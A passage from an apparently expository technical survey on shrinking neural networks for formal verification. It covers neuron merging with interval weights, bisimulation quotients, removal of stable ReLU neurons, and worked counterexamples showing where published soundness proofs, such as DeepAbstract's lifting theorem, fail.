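A bound on the sample error is stronger because it limits the difference between the outputs on each sampled input. A robustness proof needs a bound on the regional error, which is the largest difference over all inputs in the region, and nearly all of those inputs are outside the sample.

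A network with two hidden neurons shows how far apart the sample and regional errors can be. Let

y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(2x − 1),

and let the only sample be x = 1. Both neurons have the value 1 there, so their distance is 0 and DeepAbstract can merge them. The outgoing weights 1 and −1 add up to 0, and the merged network outputs 0 for every x.

This is exactly right at x = 1. But for x between 0.9 and 1.1, both neurons are active and y = x − (2x − 1) = 1 − x, which ranges from −0.1 to 0.1. The merged network satisfies y ≤ 0.05 on this region, but the original network does not, since its output is 0.1 at x = 0.9.

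Adding samples at 0.9 and 1.1 would reveal the problem here. Sampling the corners doesn't work in general, because a region around an MNIST image has 784 dimensions and therefore 2⁷⁸⁴ corners, too many to sample, and the largest error may not be at a corner.

### Two gaps in the lifting theorem

DeepAbstract's lifting theorem, which is meant to prevent such mistakes by widening the bounds, fails in this example. The merged weight is 0, so the formula multiplies û′ + ε and l̂′ − ε by 0, and the lifted range for y is [0, 0]. This would "prove" the false property y ≤ 0.05. The theorem does not hold as stated, for two separate reasons.

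Its definition of ε uses distances on the samples, but the proof treats ε as a bound over the whole region. The proof assumes that the representative's upper bound plus ε is at least the upper bound of every neuron in the cluster. The definition does not guarantee this, and in the example ε is 0.

A correct value of ε would still not be enough. The largest difference between the two neurons on the region is 0.1, but with ε = 0.1 the lifted range remains [0, 0], because the merged weight is still 0. The proof assumes that the positive part of a sum of weights equals the sum of their positive parts, which is false when the weights have different signs. For the weights 1 and −1, the positive part of the sum is 0, but the sum of the positive parts is 1.

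If ε did bound the differences over the region, the formula would be correct for any cluster whose outgoing weights to each neuron in the next layer all had the same sign. Elboher and colleagues' pos and neg classes ensure this, but k-means clustering doesn't, because it ignores outgoing weights.

The repair follows from writing out what a cluster contributes to a neuron in the next layer. Let r be the representative, let zₘ be the value of neuron m in the original network, and let wₘ be its outgoing weight. Then

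Σ wₘzₘ = (Σ wₘ)zᵣ + Σ wₘ(zₘ − zᵣ).

The merged network computes the first term on the right and omits the second. If |zₘ − zᵣ| is at most eₘ everywhere in the region, the omitted term lies between −Σ|wₘ|eₘ and Σ|wₘ|eₘ. A verifier can add this range to the next layer's bounds and repeat the calculation for each later layer. In the example, the representative has no error and the deleted neuron contributes |−1| × 0.1 = 0.1, so the repaired range for y is [−0.1, 0.1], which is exact.

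There does not seem to be a published correction, and later descriptions treat the guarantee as valid. Ladner and Althoff report that DeepAbstract keeps 80–90% of the neurons when "formal error bounds are demanded". The *nn safety* page of the research group, LiVe Lab, states that DeepAbstract and LiNNA reduce networks "while keeping guarantees".

DeepPoly proved the original network robust for 197 of the 200 images, so at least 192 of the 195 lifted conclusions were true despite these gaps. Using Euclidean distance may have helped by making ε large. If two neurons differ by only 0.01 on each of 1,000 samples, their distance is about 0.32, which might well exceed their largest difference in a small region. But the method does not guarantee this, so the lifted results are not proofs.

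### The cost of bounding errors over a region

The repaired method needs the bounds eₘ, which a tool would have to calculate from the original neurons. The quickest way is to bound each neuron separately and subtract. On the region from 0.9 to 1.1, ReLU(x) lies between 0.9 and 1.1, and ReLU(2x − 1) lies between 0.8 and 1.2. Subtracting these ranges bounds the difference at 0.3, three times the true maximum. Tracking how both neurons depend on x gives a tighter bound but takes more computation, which reduces the time saved by merging.

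The 2020 experiment therefore doesn't show how many neurons a sound version of DeepAbstract could remove. Regional errors might be smaller than the Euclidean distances used there, since each query concerns a small region around one image. But the repaired formula uses the absolute values of the weights, which would widen the bounds wherever the original formula allowed weights to cancel.

A tool can also merge neurons according to their bounds over all permitted inputs, so it needs no sample data to decide which ones to merge. Ladner and Althoff do this, as does *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025). These methods carry the error from merging through the network as an interval.

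## Carrying the merging error as intervals

An abstract network can represent the error from merging neurons by using intervals instead of single numbers for some of its weights or biases. It then outputs a range for each input. If this range always contains the original network's output, a proof about the whole range also holds for the original network. Unlike Elboher and colleagues' merge rule, this approach does not require neurons to be divided into classes or the network to have a single output.

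### Interval weights

*Abstraction based Output Range Analysis for Neural Networks* (Prabhakar and Rahimi Afzal, 2019) introduced interval neural networks, in which every weight and bias is an interval. Picking one number from each interval gives an ordinary network. The output range for an input consists of the outputs of all such networks.

To build one, their tool divides each hidden layer into groups and replaces each group with one abstract neuron. The weight from group A to group B becomes

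[|A|·w_min, |A|·w_max],

where |A| is the number of neurons in A, and w_min and w_max are the smallest and largest weights from any neuron in A to any neuron in B. The bias of a group ranges from the smallest to the largest bias in it. In one of their examples, two neurons feed two others through the weights 7, 10, 8 and 11, so the new weight is [14, 22].

Without the factor |A|, the abstraction is unsound. Suppose a network has one input x, two hidden neurons that both equal ReLU(x), and an output that adds them. At x = 1, the output is 2. If we merge the hidden neurons and leave out the factor, both remaining weights are exactly 1, so the abstract network can only output 1. With the factor, the outgoing weight is 2 and the output is correct.

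The proof of soundness shows that the abstract neuron can always take the average value of its group. Let the n neurons in a group have values vᵢ with average v̄, and let wᵢ be their weights to some later neuron. Since no vᵢ is negative, their total contribution Σwᵢvᵢ lies between n·w_min·v̄ and n·w_max·v̄. So the interval from n·w_min to n·w_max contains a weight w for which w·v̄ equals that contribution. The abstract neuron can take the value v̄ because incoming weights between those of two neurons can produce any input sum between the two neurons' sums, and ReLU is continuous. Repeating this argument for each layer shows that the abstract network can produce the original output.

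The range can still be very wide. Take the previous section's example, y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(2x − 1), with x between 0.9 and 1.1. Here y = 1 − x, which lies between −0.1 and 0.1. Merging the two neurons gives an incoming weight of [1, 2], a bias of [−1, 0] and an outgoing weight of [−2, 2]. The abstract neuron can therefore take any value from 0 to 2.2, and y can take any value from −4.4 to 4.4, a range 44 times as wide as the true one. (Prabhakar and Rahimi Afzal also apply a ReLU to the output, which would remove the negative half.)

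### Computing the output range

Prabhakar and Rahimi Afzal compute the range by mixed-integer linear programming, which finds the largest or smallest value of a linear expression under linear constraints when some variables must be whole numbers. Treating each weight as a variable would make the constraints nonlinear, because the weight is multiplied by a neuron's value. They avoid this by using only the ends of each interval. If a neuron has the value x′ and the neurons before it have the values xₛ, the constraints are

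- Σ Wˡxₛ + bˡ ≤ x′ and 0 ≤ x′
- x′ ≤ Σ Wᵘxₛ + bᵘ + Mq and x′ ≤ M(1 − q).

Wˡ and Wᵘ are the lower and upper bounds on the weights, bˡ and bᵘ are the lower and upper bounds on the bias, and M is larger than any value the neuron can reach. The variable q is 0 or 1. If q = 0, x′ lies between the two sums, and if q = 1, x′ is 0.

These constraints are correct only if no xₛ is negative, a condition missing from their theorem. It holds after a ReLU but can fail for the network's inputs. With an input of −1, a weight interval of [1, 2] and a bias of 3, the neuron can take any value from 1 to 2. But the constraints require x′ to be at least 2 and at most 1, so the solver would wrongly rule out this input. Measuring each input from its lower bound fixes the problem, as it did for Elboher and colleagues' merge rule.

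Prabhakar and Rahimi Afzal tested the method on the ACAS Xu networks and reported detailed results for one of them. They grouped neurons at random into 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 abstract neurons (presumably per layer) and tried 30 groupings for each size. Gurobi, a commercial solver, did not finish on the original network. Using more abstract neurons gave a lower upper bound on the output but took much longer. With 2 abstract neurons, the upper bound varied by a factor of 2 depending on the grouping. They did not report whether any of these ranges was tight enough to prove a property.

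Later results suggest that heavy merging makes the ranges useless. INNAbstract, a 2023 tool by Boudardara and colleagues, also uses interval weights and can reduce an ACAS Xu network to 10 neurons. According to Ladner and Althoff, its output ranges then have a radius of up to 10¹⁷, too wide to verify the required properties. One reason is that the range can grow at every layer. If a layer's 50 neurons are merged into one and their outgoing weights lie between −1 and 1, the new interval weight can be as wide as [−50, 50]. Six such layers could multiply the range by 50⁶, or about 16 billion.

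The GINNACER abstraction is designed to avoid loose bounds near one chosen input. Its bounds hold for all inputs, and at the chosen input it reproduces the original network's output exactly. *Towards Global Neural Network Abstractions with Locally Exact Reconstruction* reports that GINNACER's bounds are several orders of magnitude tighter than those of existing techniques.

### Other weight sets and activation functions

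An interval limits each weight separately. Sotoudeh and Thakur (2020), in *Abstract Neural Networks*, generalised the construction to other sets of weights, such as octagons and polyhedra. An octagon can also limit the sum or difference of two weights, and a polyhedron can use any linear constraints.

An octagon tightens the bounds somewhat in the example. One merged neuron has weight 1 and bias 0, and the other has weight 2 and bias −1. The intervals also allow weight 2 with bias 0, which fits neither neuron. If we treat the bias as the weight of a constant input, an octagon can include the constraint that weight and bias add to 1. The abstract neuron then lies between 0.8 and 1.2, and y between −2.4 and 2.4. The outgoing weight still ranges over [−2, 2], so most of the looseness remains. Sotoudeh and Thakur did no experiments, so we don't know whether tighter sets would be worth the extra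 computation.

They also worked out which activation functions make the construction sound. Two conditions are sufficient:

1. The function never outputs a negative number.
2. For any list of inputs, the average of the function's outputs is also its output at some point between the smallest and the largest input. Every continuous function satisfies this condition.

Leaky ReLU, which shrinks negative numbers instead of replacing them with 0, violates the first condition. Suppose it halves them and a network has two hidden neurons, φ(x) and φ(−x), each feeding a separate output. At x = 1 the outputs are 1 and −0.5. After merging, both outputs depend on the same neuron through interval weights of [0, 2], so they can't have opposite signs.

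A threshold function that keeps numbers of at least 1 and replaces all others with 0 violates the second condition. With the same two hidden neurons and an output that sums them, the input x = 1 gives the output 1 + 0 = 1. The merged neuron can only be 0 or 1, and its outgoing weight is 2, so the merged network outputs 0 or 2.

The first condition is easy to satisfy if the function has a lower limit. We can add a constant to its output and subtract the effect in the next layer, which takes at most one extra neuron per layer. For tanh, adding 1 is enough for every input. Leaky ReLU has no lower limit, so the constant depends on the input region. GELU is continuous and never falls below about −0.17, so adding a constant should also work for it, although Elboher and colleagues' merge rule can't handle it.

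### Replacing neurons with constant ranges

Ladner and Althoff merge neurons separately for each verification query, which lets them use the bounds on the permitted inputs. They implemented the method in CORA, a toolbox that verifies networks by pushing sets of values through them. It works as follows:

1. Compute lower and upper bounds for each neuron in the next hidden layer.
2. Form *merge buckets*. A bucket contains the neurons whose values stay within a tolerance δ of some value y for all permitted inputs.
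3. Delete these neurons, multiply their ranges by their outgoing weights, and add the results to the biases of the following layer.

If the deleted neurons have bounds [lₘ, uₘ] and weights wₘ to a later neuron, that neuron's bias b becomes the interval b + Σwₘ[lₘ, uₘ]. Liu and colleagues' Freeze operation also replaces a neuron with a bound, but keeps only the end of the range that raises the output.

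In the example, ReLU(x) lies between 0.9 and 1.1, and ReLU(2x − 1) lies between 0.8 and 1.2. Both fit into a bucket with y = 1 and δ = 0.2. The output's bias becomes [0.9, 1.1] − [0.8, 1.2] = [−0.3, 0.3].

The error depends on how narrow each neuron's range is, not on how similar the neurons are, although Ladner and Althoff describe the method as merging similar neurons. The formula uses each neuron's own range and does not contain y. A neuron that stays near 0 and another that stays near 5 could therefore be deleted together with no more error than two neurons that both stay near 0.

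The tool has two ways to choose y. Static buckets use the values at which an activation function levels off, such as 0 and 1 for sigmoid. Dynamic buckets use the midpoints of the neurons' ranges. This suits convolutional networks because neighbouring pixels often have similar colour values that are far from 0 and 1.

### What the intervals lose

The table compares the ranges for the example.

| Method | Range for y, with x from 0.9 to 1.1 | Range for y at x = 1 |
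|---|---|---|
| Original network | [−0.1, 0.1] | 0 |
| Constant ranges, computed for the region in that column | [−0.3, 0.3] | 0 |
| Octagon of weights | [−2.4, 2.4] | [−2, 2] |
| Interval weights | [−4.4, 4.4] | [−4, 4] |

All three abstractions lose the correlation between the two neurons. In the original network, the neurons rise and fall together, so most of their change cancels in the output. Constant ranges allow ReLU(x) = 1.1 with ReLU(2x − 1) = 0.8, though no input produces this pair. Interval weights lose more, because they no longer record that one neuron has the outgoing weight 1 and the other −1. As the region shrinks to a point, the error of constant ranges disappears but that of interval weights remains.

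On wide regions, interval weights can be better than constant ranges because the abstract neuron still depends on the input, which is also why merging can beat Freeze. In the earlier example, ReLU(x) + ReLU(0.9x) − 1.9·ReLU(x), the true output is always 0 for x between 0 and 1. Merging the first two neurons with interval weights keeps the output between −0.1 and 0.1, while replacing them with constant ranges allows anything from −1.9 to 1.9.

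### Network sizes and running times

Ladner and Althoff tested their method on 100 correctly classified images per dataset. The table shows some of their results for two MNIST networks with six hidden layers of 200 neurons. "Kept" is the share of neurons that remained, and "verified" is the number of images verified on the reduced network as a percentage of those verified on the original.

| Input radius | Tolerance δ | Sigmoid: kept / verified | ReLU: kept / verified |
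|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 0.1 | 24% / 69% | 55% / 76% |
| 0.005 | 0.01 | 37% / 99% | 55% / 100% |
| 0.005 | 0.0001 | 64% / 100% | 56% / 100% |
| 0.001 | 0.1 | 13% / 98% | 31% / 92% |
| 0.001 | 0.01 | 28% / 100% | 28% / 100% |
| 0.001 | 0.0001 | 59% / 100% | 29% / 100% |

A larger tolerance removes many more neurons from the sigmoid network but makes almost no difference on the ReLU network, where most of the deleted neurons are inactive for every permitted input. Deleting those neurons causes no error, so the intervals contribute little to the reduction there. A larger tolerance can even leave more neurons than a smaller one, as it did for ReLU at radius 0.001, because the error from earlier layers widens the ranges in later ones and fewer neurons then fit into a bucket.

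Three MNIST networks with two, four or six layers of 256 neurons shrank even more, to between 5% and 15% of their neurons at a radius of 0.01, and the tool still verified all the images. Convolutional networks for CIFAR-10 shrank to about 10%. On MNIST networks with six layers of 100, 200 or 500 neurons, Ladner and Althoff's reductions were similar to those DeepAbstract achieves when it only has to preserve accuracy, but theirs are sound.

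Running time fell roughly in line with the number of neurons. Verification took 0.97 seconds on average for an original sigmoid network and 3.76 seconds for an original convolutional one. In another test, the tool also merged similar pixels before the first layer, which left 28 inputs on average instead of 784. This cut the average time from 4.59 to 0.78 seconds.

These comparisons of CORA with and without merging show that merging makes CORA faster, but not that it lets CORA prove new properties. Merging only adds error to CORA's bounds, so it would mainly help with queries too slow to run on the original network. The input regions were also small, which kept the neurons' ranges narrow.

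### Refinement without counterexamples

Choosing δ by hand is difficult because its effect on the network's size is hard to predict. Ladner and Althoff's tool therefore starts from the share of neurons to keep. In each layer, it multiplies δ by ten until few enough neurons remain, then uses a binary search to find a δ that gives the desired share. If the reduced network is too imprecise for a proof, the tool increases the share and tries again, ending with the original network if necessary. For one difficult MNIST image, 30% of the neurons were enough.

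Unlike the CEGAR loop, this refinement does not use a counterexample to decide which neurons to restore. A larger network isn't always more precise, because the tool may delete different neurons in each round. Bassan and colleagues prove that precision improves if each round deletes only neurons that the previous round deleted.

A tool can refine the input region instead of the network. For ACAS Xu, Ladner and Althoff split the region repeatedly along the input to which the output is most sensitive. In the example, splitting at x = 1 and computing new constant ranges for each half limits y to [−0.1, 0.2] on one half and [−0.2, 0.1] on the other, so the overall range of y shrinks from [−0.3, 0.3] to [−0.2, 0.2].

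In the ACAS Xu test, however, the tool merged neurons only once and reused the reduced network for every part of the region. This is sound, because bounds that hold for the whole region also hold for each part, and it saves time. But the bias intervals don't narrow, so splitting improves only the bounds on the remaining neurons. For the one property reported, the tool kept 61% of the neurons and the time fell from 7.38 to 4.21 seconds.

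Ladner and Althoff also reused a reduced network that controlled a simulated quadrotor. Once the quadrotor had almost settled at its target altitude, they reduced the network for a slightly enlarged set of states. The tool could reuse the reduced network for 60% of the remaining control steps and used the original for the rest.

### Proofs that another program can check

Invalid results such as those Zhao and colleagues found are a reason to have a separate program check each proof. Marabou's proof certificates allow this, but a certificate for a merged network does not show that the merging was sound. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) proposes a proof in two parts:

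- The first part shows that the abstract network over-approximates the original. For each layer, the checker confirms that the remaining weights match the original ones and that the bias intervals account for every deleted neuron.
- The second part is Marabou's proof that the abstract network satisfies the property.

Marabou requires each bias to be a single number. The paper gives two ways to encode an interval: replacing the neuron's equation with a lower and an upper inequality, or adding an input variable that can take any value in the interval and feeds directly into the neuron.

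The procedure first runs a verifier without producing a proof, and refines the network if the verifier finds a spurious counterexample. It generates the two parts only after the verifier succeeds. The checker could use exact arithmetic, which would be slower but avoid rounding errors.

The proposal predicts that smaller networks will give smaller proofs, because the size of Marabou's proof depends on how many cases it has to split. The proposal describes itself as preliminary and has not been implemented or evaluated, so the savings are hypothetical. Checking the first part also adds some work.

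### Explanations with a guarantee

Bassan and colleagues use the same merging method to explain why a network gives an image a certain label. A *sufficient explanation* is a set of pixels whose values guarantee the label, however the other pixels change within a given radius. The explanation is minimal if removing any one pixel from the set breaks the guarantee.

The standard method for finding an explanation starts with every pixel included. For each pixel in turn, a verifier checks whether the label is still guaranteed if that pixel can change along with those already removed. If so, the method removes that pixel too. This takes one query per pixel, so an image can need hundreds or thousands.

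Bassan and colleagues run these queries on a reduced network. If a proof succeeds there, it also holds for the original, and the pixel can be dropped from the explanation. If it fails, the tool looks for a counterexample and tests it on the original network. If the counterexample holds there too, the pixel must stay. Otherwise, the tool keeps more neurons and tries again. Early queries let only a few pixels change, so most neurons have narrow ranges and a small network is often enough.

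They compared this method with running every query on the original network, using CORA for both. The table gives average times for complete explanations, and average explanation sizes when they stopped both methods at a time limit. GTSRB is a dataset of traffic signs.

| Dataset | Seconds: original network | Seconds: with refinement | Time limit in seconds | Pixels or colour values left: original network | Pixels or colour values left: with refinement |
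|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 208 | 122 | 100 | 409 | 204 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,838 | 1,181 | 1,000 | 449 | 308 |
| GTSRB | 23,504 | 10,235 | 10,000 | 502 | 231 |

Refinement reduced the time by 36% to 56%. The method also gave much smaller explanations within the time limit, although their sizes varied widely between images. On CIFAR-10, a network that always kept 90% of its neurons did almost as well, with an average explanation size of 311, so most of the gain there seems to come from removing a few neurons rather than from refinement. Refinement helped more on MNIST, where it left 204 pixels, compared with 286 for a network that always kept 50% of its neurons, the best fixed share.

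Anchors and SIS, which rely on sampling, offer no such guarantee. On MNIST, only 25% of Anchors' explanations and 22% of SIS's were sufficient. All of Bassan and colleagues' explanations are sufficient, but the guarantee that they are minimal also depends on the verifier. Even on the original network, an incomplete verifier may fail to prove that a pixel can change safely, and the pixel then stays in the explanation unnecessarily.

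## Exact reduction, pruning and distillation

Some reductions leave a network's output unchanged, for instance by merging neurons that have the same value on every permitted input. Every proof and counterexample then carries over to the original network, but there may be few neurons that can be merged this way. Pruning and distillation, the usual ways to shrink a network for practical use, can remove far more but give no guarantee about the original.

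### Bisimulation

Prabhakar (2021), in *Bisimulations for Neural Network Reduction*, adapted a classical notion of equivalence between the states of a system. Divide the neurons of each layer into groups. The grouping is a *bisimulation* if any two neurons in the same group have

- the same activation function,
- the same bias, and
- the same total incoming weight from each group in the previous layer.

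Only the totals have to match, so the individual weights can differ. Take a network with inputs x₁ and x₂ and

- a = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and b = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)
- c = ReLU(a + 3b) and d = ReLU(2a + 2b)
- y = c + 2d.

Neurons a and b have the same weights, so they can share a group. Neurons c and d receive different weights from a and b, but the total is 4 for both, so they can share a group too. The reduced network, called the quotient, has one neuron per group. The weight from one group to another is the total weight that each neuron in the second group receives from the first. Here the quotient consists of a′ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), c′ = ReLU(4a′) and y = 3c′.

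The proof that the output stays the same goes layer by layer. Suppose all neurons in a group have the value v, and their weights to a neuron in the next layer are w₁, …, wₙ. The group contributes w₁v + … + wₙv = (w₁ + … + wₙ)v, so only the total weight matters. Two neurons in the same group of the next layer therefore receive the same sum and take the same value. This argument works for any activation function and any number of outputs, unlike the merge rule of Elboher and colleagues.

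To find the coarsest bisimulation, Prabhakar's algorithm starts with large groups and splits them:

1. In each layer, group all neurons that have the same activation function and bias.
2. Look for a group whose members receive different totals from some group in the previous layer.
3. Split that group by total, and repeat until there is nothing left to split.

The algorithm never separates two neurons that belong together in some bisimulation, because if their totals from a large group differ, their totals from at least one smaller group inside it must differ too. It takes time O(n̂(m + n log n)) for a network with n neurons and m connections, where n̂ is the number of neurons in the quotient.

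The printed algorithm puts all the inputs into one group and never splits it, so its quotient is guaranteed to match the original only on inputs whose coordinates are all equal. For example, it would merge ReLU(x₁) with ReLU(x₂). Starting with each input in its own group fixes this.

### Neurons with proportional weights

The algorithm is fast because it only compares weights, but this also means it can leave redundant neurons unmerged. For example, if one neuron computes ReLU(x) and another computes ReLU(2x), the second output is always twice the first, but no bisimulation groups them because their incoming weights, 1 and 2, differ. The smallest quotient, which comes from the coarsest bisimulation, may therefore be larger than the smallest equivalent network.

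*Compressing neural networks via formal methods* (Ressi, Romanello and colleagues, 2024) merges neurons whose incoming weights and biases differ only by a positive factor. For example, if ReLU(2x) has an outgoing weight of 3, the method deletes it and adds 2 × 3 = 6 to the outgoing weight of ReLU(x). This works because ReLU(ry) = r·ReLU(y) for positive r. Leaky ReLU also has this property, but sigmoid and tanh do not.

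Their definition fails when two neighbouring layers both contain such neurons. Let r₁ = ReLU(x), r₂ = ReLU(2x), s₁ = ReLU(r₁ + 3r₂) and s₂ = ReLU(2r₁ + 2r₂). The definition compares plain totals of the incoming weights, which are 4 for both s₁ and s₂, so it treats the two as equal. But for positive x, s₁ is 7x and s₂ is 6x. The totals have to count the weights from r₂ twice, because r₂ is twice as large as r₁. The experiments by Ressi and colleagues avoid the problem because they prune only one layer.

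Trained networks probably contain few exact coincidences of either kind. Prabhakar did no experiments and expects that many networks have no bisimulation that merges many neurons. Ressi and colleagues created the redundancy themselves. In one test, they overwrote the weights of 96 of a layer's 128 neurons with combinations of the other 32 and then retrained the rest of the network. Their method could remove all 96 without changing the output when every weight in the layer was positive, but accuracy fell quickly when the layer had weights of both signs.

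### Neurons that are always inactive or always active

A verifier can find redundant neurons that comparing weights misses. Gokulanathan, Feldsher and colleagues (2019), in *Simplifying Neural Networks using Formal Verification*, searched the 45 ACAS Xu networks for hidden neurons that output 0 on every input, since deleting these doesn't change the network's output. They first ran each network on 20,000 random inputs, which left 1,069 of the 13,500 neurons as candidates. They then used Marabou to check whether any input could activate each candidate, using only the layers up to that neuron.

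With a limit of four hours per query, Marabou proved that 535 candidates were removable, found inputs that activate 15 others, and timed out on the remaining 519. The tool removed 4% of the neurons on average, and 29 of 300 in the best case. Even if every timed-out candidate were removable, the total would be below 8%.

These proofs are slightly weaker than the claim that the simplified network is "completely equivalent" to the original. Marabou could not express "not equal to 0", so the queries tested whether a neuron's value could reach 0.01. A removed neuron could still, in principle, take a smaller positive value, although other thresholds gave almost the same set of removable neurons.

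In *Lossless Compression of Deep Neural Networks*, Serra, Kumar and Ramalingam (2020) also remove some neurons that are always active. Such a neuron is a linear function of the previous layer, because the ReLU never changes its value. Let x₁ and x₂ lie between 0 and 1, and let p = ReLU(x₁ + 1), q = ReLU(x₂ + 1) and r = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + 3). All three are always active, so r = p + q + 1. If r has an outgoing weight of 5, the tool can delete r, add 5 to the outgoing weights of p and q, and add 5 to the next neuron's bias. Unlike LiNNA's equations, the equation for r holds for every permitted input, not just for samples.

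A neuron is *stable* on a set of inputs if it is active on all of them or inactive on all of them. Serra and colleagues find stable neurons by mixed-integer linear programming. The number they find depends heavily on training, in particular on ℓ₁ regularisation, which penalises the sum of the weights' absolute values. The table gives averages for MNIST networks with two hidden layers of 100 neurons.

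| Strength of ℓ₁ regularisation | Accuracy | Removed from first layer | Removed from second layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98.00% | 0 | 0 |
| 0.0001 | 98.14% | 18.6 | 11.1 |
| 0.0005 | 97.14% | 36.7 | 24.9 |

A little regularisation improved accuracy and made 15% of the neurons removable. Without it, the tool found nothing to remove.

Solving a separate optimisation problem for each neuron is slow. Serra, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Up Exact Neural Network Compression by ReLU Stability*, instead search for inputs that put as many neurons as possible into a state (active or inactive) those neurons have not yet been seen in. When no such input exists, every neuron seen in only one state is stable. On CIFAR-10 networks, this was typically 183 times faster than the previous method. On sufficiently large MNIST networks, it removed about 20% of the neurons and 40% of the connections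 with no loss of accuracy compared with unregularised training.

They also tried a shortcut that treats a neuron as stable if it never changes state on the training images. This marked 32% of neurons in MNIST networks and 41% in CIFAR-10 networks as stable. About 1% of those neurons changed state on test images, so the shortcut is useful for compression but not for proofs.

### Exact reduction for a single query

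All of these reductions cover the network's whole input domain, but many more neurons are stable in the small region of a robustness query. Ladner and Althoff benefited from this, since most of the neurons they deleted from ReLU networks were inactive throughout the region.

*Expediting Neural Network Verification via Network Reduction* (Zhong, Wang and Khoo, 2023) removes stable neurons separately for each query. Finding all of them is NP-hard, so the tool uses fast bound propagation and keeps any neuron it cannot prove stable. It deletes the stably inactive neurons and replaces the stably active ones as follows.

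When many always-active neurons feed a layer of n neurons, their combined contribution to each of those n neurons is a linear function of the previous layer, so n new neurons can replace them. In an example by Zhong and colleagues, with both inputs between −1 and 1, three active neurons feed two outputs. Their contributions are x₁ − x₂ + 1 and 3x₁ + x₂ + 7. The second is always positive, so a ReLU leaves it unchanged. The first can fall to −1, so the tool adds 1 before the ReLU and subtracts it afterwards. The tool starts from the last hidden layer, where n is the number of outputs and therefore usually small.

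On 12 image classifiers, the reduced networks had on average 10.6 times fewer ReLU neurons than the originals. Zhong and colleagues tested them with α,β-CROWN, the verifier that won the international competitions in 2021 and 2022. It ran 1.52 times as fast on average as it did on the originals, and proved 11 more of the 359 properties within five minutes each. The largest network shrank from 286,820 neurons to about 7,200, and its verification became 2.52 times as fast.

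The speedup is much smaller than the reduction in size, probably because a verifier never needs to split on a stable neuron. Still, this result is better evidence than the merging experiments, which used Marabou and Planet, because it shows that a reduction can help a leading verifier. The reduction also adds no error, so it cannot cause spurious counterexamples.

### Nearly equal weights

To merge more neurons, Prabhakar also defines a *δ-bisimulation*, in which the biases and the total weights within a group can differ by up to δ. The reduced network is then no longer unique. For example, if three neurons receive the weights 0.8, 1.0 and 1.2 from a single input and δ = 0.2, the second can merge with either of the others, but all three cannot merge together, so there is no single coarsest grouping. The merged neuron can also take its weight from either member of its group.

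Prabhakar bounds the difference between the outputs of the two networks by

b((2a)ᵏ − 1)/(2a − 1), where a = λsw and b = λ(pM + 1)δ.

Here k is the number of layers after the input, s the largest number of neurons in a layer, w the largest absolute weight and p the largest number of groups in a layer. M is meant to bound the neurons' values, and λ is 1 for ReLU. Chau and colleagues identified the paper's (2/a)ᵏ as a misprint for (2a)ᵏ.

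The bound grows quickly with depth because every layer can multiply the error. A neuron may add up s incoming errors, each multiplied by a weight of up to w. With 50 neurons per layer and weights of at most 0.1, a is 5, and for seven layers the formula multiplies b by 1,111,111. In a real network, many errors cancel and most weights are smaller than the largest one, but a worst-case bound must also hold when neither is true.

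The factor of 2 is unnecessary. It comes from requiring neurons in the same group to have similar values, and the proof for a single layer does not use that requirement. Without the factor, the multiplier in the example falls to 19,531, the same as in the earlier example for LiNNA's bound.

More seriously, Prabhakar's choice of M can be too small. Prabhakar multiplies the largest input by a bound on how quickly the neurons' values change with the input, which ignores the biases. Let h = ReLU(x + 100) and y = ReLU(h) + ReLU(1.01h). With δ = 0.01, the last two hidden neurons can merge, giving 2·ReLU(h). At x = 0, the original network outputs 201 and the merged one 200, but M is 0, so the formula bounds the difference at about 0.21. The proof works if M is instead a valid bound on the values in the merged network.

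Chau and colleagues were the first to implement this kind of merging. On MNIST networks with at least 400 neurons per layer, it removed up to 55% of the neurons without a significant loss of accuracy. Like LiNNA's results, this result concerns only accuracy on test images.

### Pruning and distillation

Pruning deletes parts of a trained network that seem unimportant, such as connections with small weights or whole neurons. Developers usually retrain the network afterwards to recover lost accuracy. Distillation trains a small network, the student, to reproduce the outputs of a large one, the teacher. Both methods are designed for good performance on data, and neither limits how far the new network can differ from the original on other inputs.

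A proof about the small network therefore does not carry over to the large one. Suppose a teacher computes y = x + 5·ReLU(x − 0.9) for x between 0 and 1, and all the training inputs are below 0.9. A student that outputs x matches the teacher on all of them. The student's output never exceeds 1, but the teacher's reaches 1.5 at x = 1. A counterexample found on the small network can still be tested directly on the large one.

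Pruning can also do harm that doesn't show up in overall accuracy. Serra and colleagues cite earlier findings that it reduces robustness and lowers accuracy much more for some classes than for others. Small weights are also an unreliable sign that a connection is unimportant. In Serra and colleagues' 2021 experiments, an exact method could delete some connections without any effect, even though their weights were so large that pruning by size would have removed them almost last.

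### Deploying the small network

The strongest reply is to deploy the small network and verify it. The missing link between the two networks then doesn't matter, because nobody uses the large one. Developers often want a small network anyway. Gokulanathan and colleagues point out that ACAS Xu has to run on drones with limited memory. Katz and colleagues likewise proved properties of the ACAS Xu networks and not of the lookup table those networks replaced, which is enough if the aircraft uses the networks.

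On MNIST, DeepAbstract's merged network was almost as accurate as the original, so for easy tasks like this there is probably little reason to keep the large network.

Using a small network instead of a large one does not help if no small network can do the task well enough, or if the large one is already in use and its owner will not replace it. It also leaves open whether the small network has kept behaviour that nobody wrote down as a property. If verification fails, retraining produces a new network that needs new proofs.

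### Bounding the difference between two networks

If the large network stays in use, a bound on the difference between the two networks' outputs can allow results about the small network to be applied to the large one, however the small network was produced. In *Approximate Bisimulation Relations for Neural Networks*, Xiang and Shao (2022) call two networks approximately bisimilar with precision ε if their outputs differ by at most ε on every permitted input. Despite the name, their definition does not match up individual neurons, so the two networks can have different numbers of layers.

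To find ε, Xiang and Shao combine the two networks into one that runs both on the same input and subtracts their outputs. If one network has fewer layers, they add layers that pass its values along unchanged. A tool then computes a set that contains every output of the combined network, and the largest value in that set gives ε. To prove a property of the large network, they enlarge the set of bad outputs by ε and verify that the small network never reaches it.

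The earlier example y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(2x − 1), with x between 0.9 and 1.1, shows how this prevents an invalid proof. DeepAbstract's merged network always outputs 0, and ε is 0.1. To prove y ≤ 0.2, the merged output must be at most 0.1, which it is. The proof of the false property y ≤ 0.05 fails because the merged output would have to be at most −0.05.

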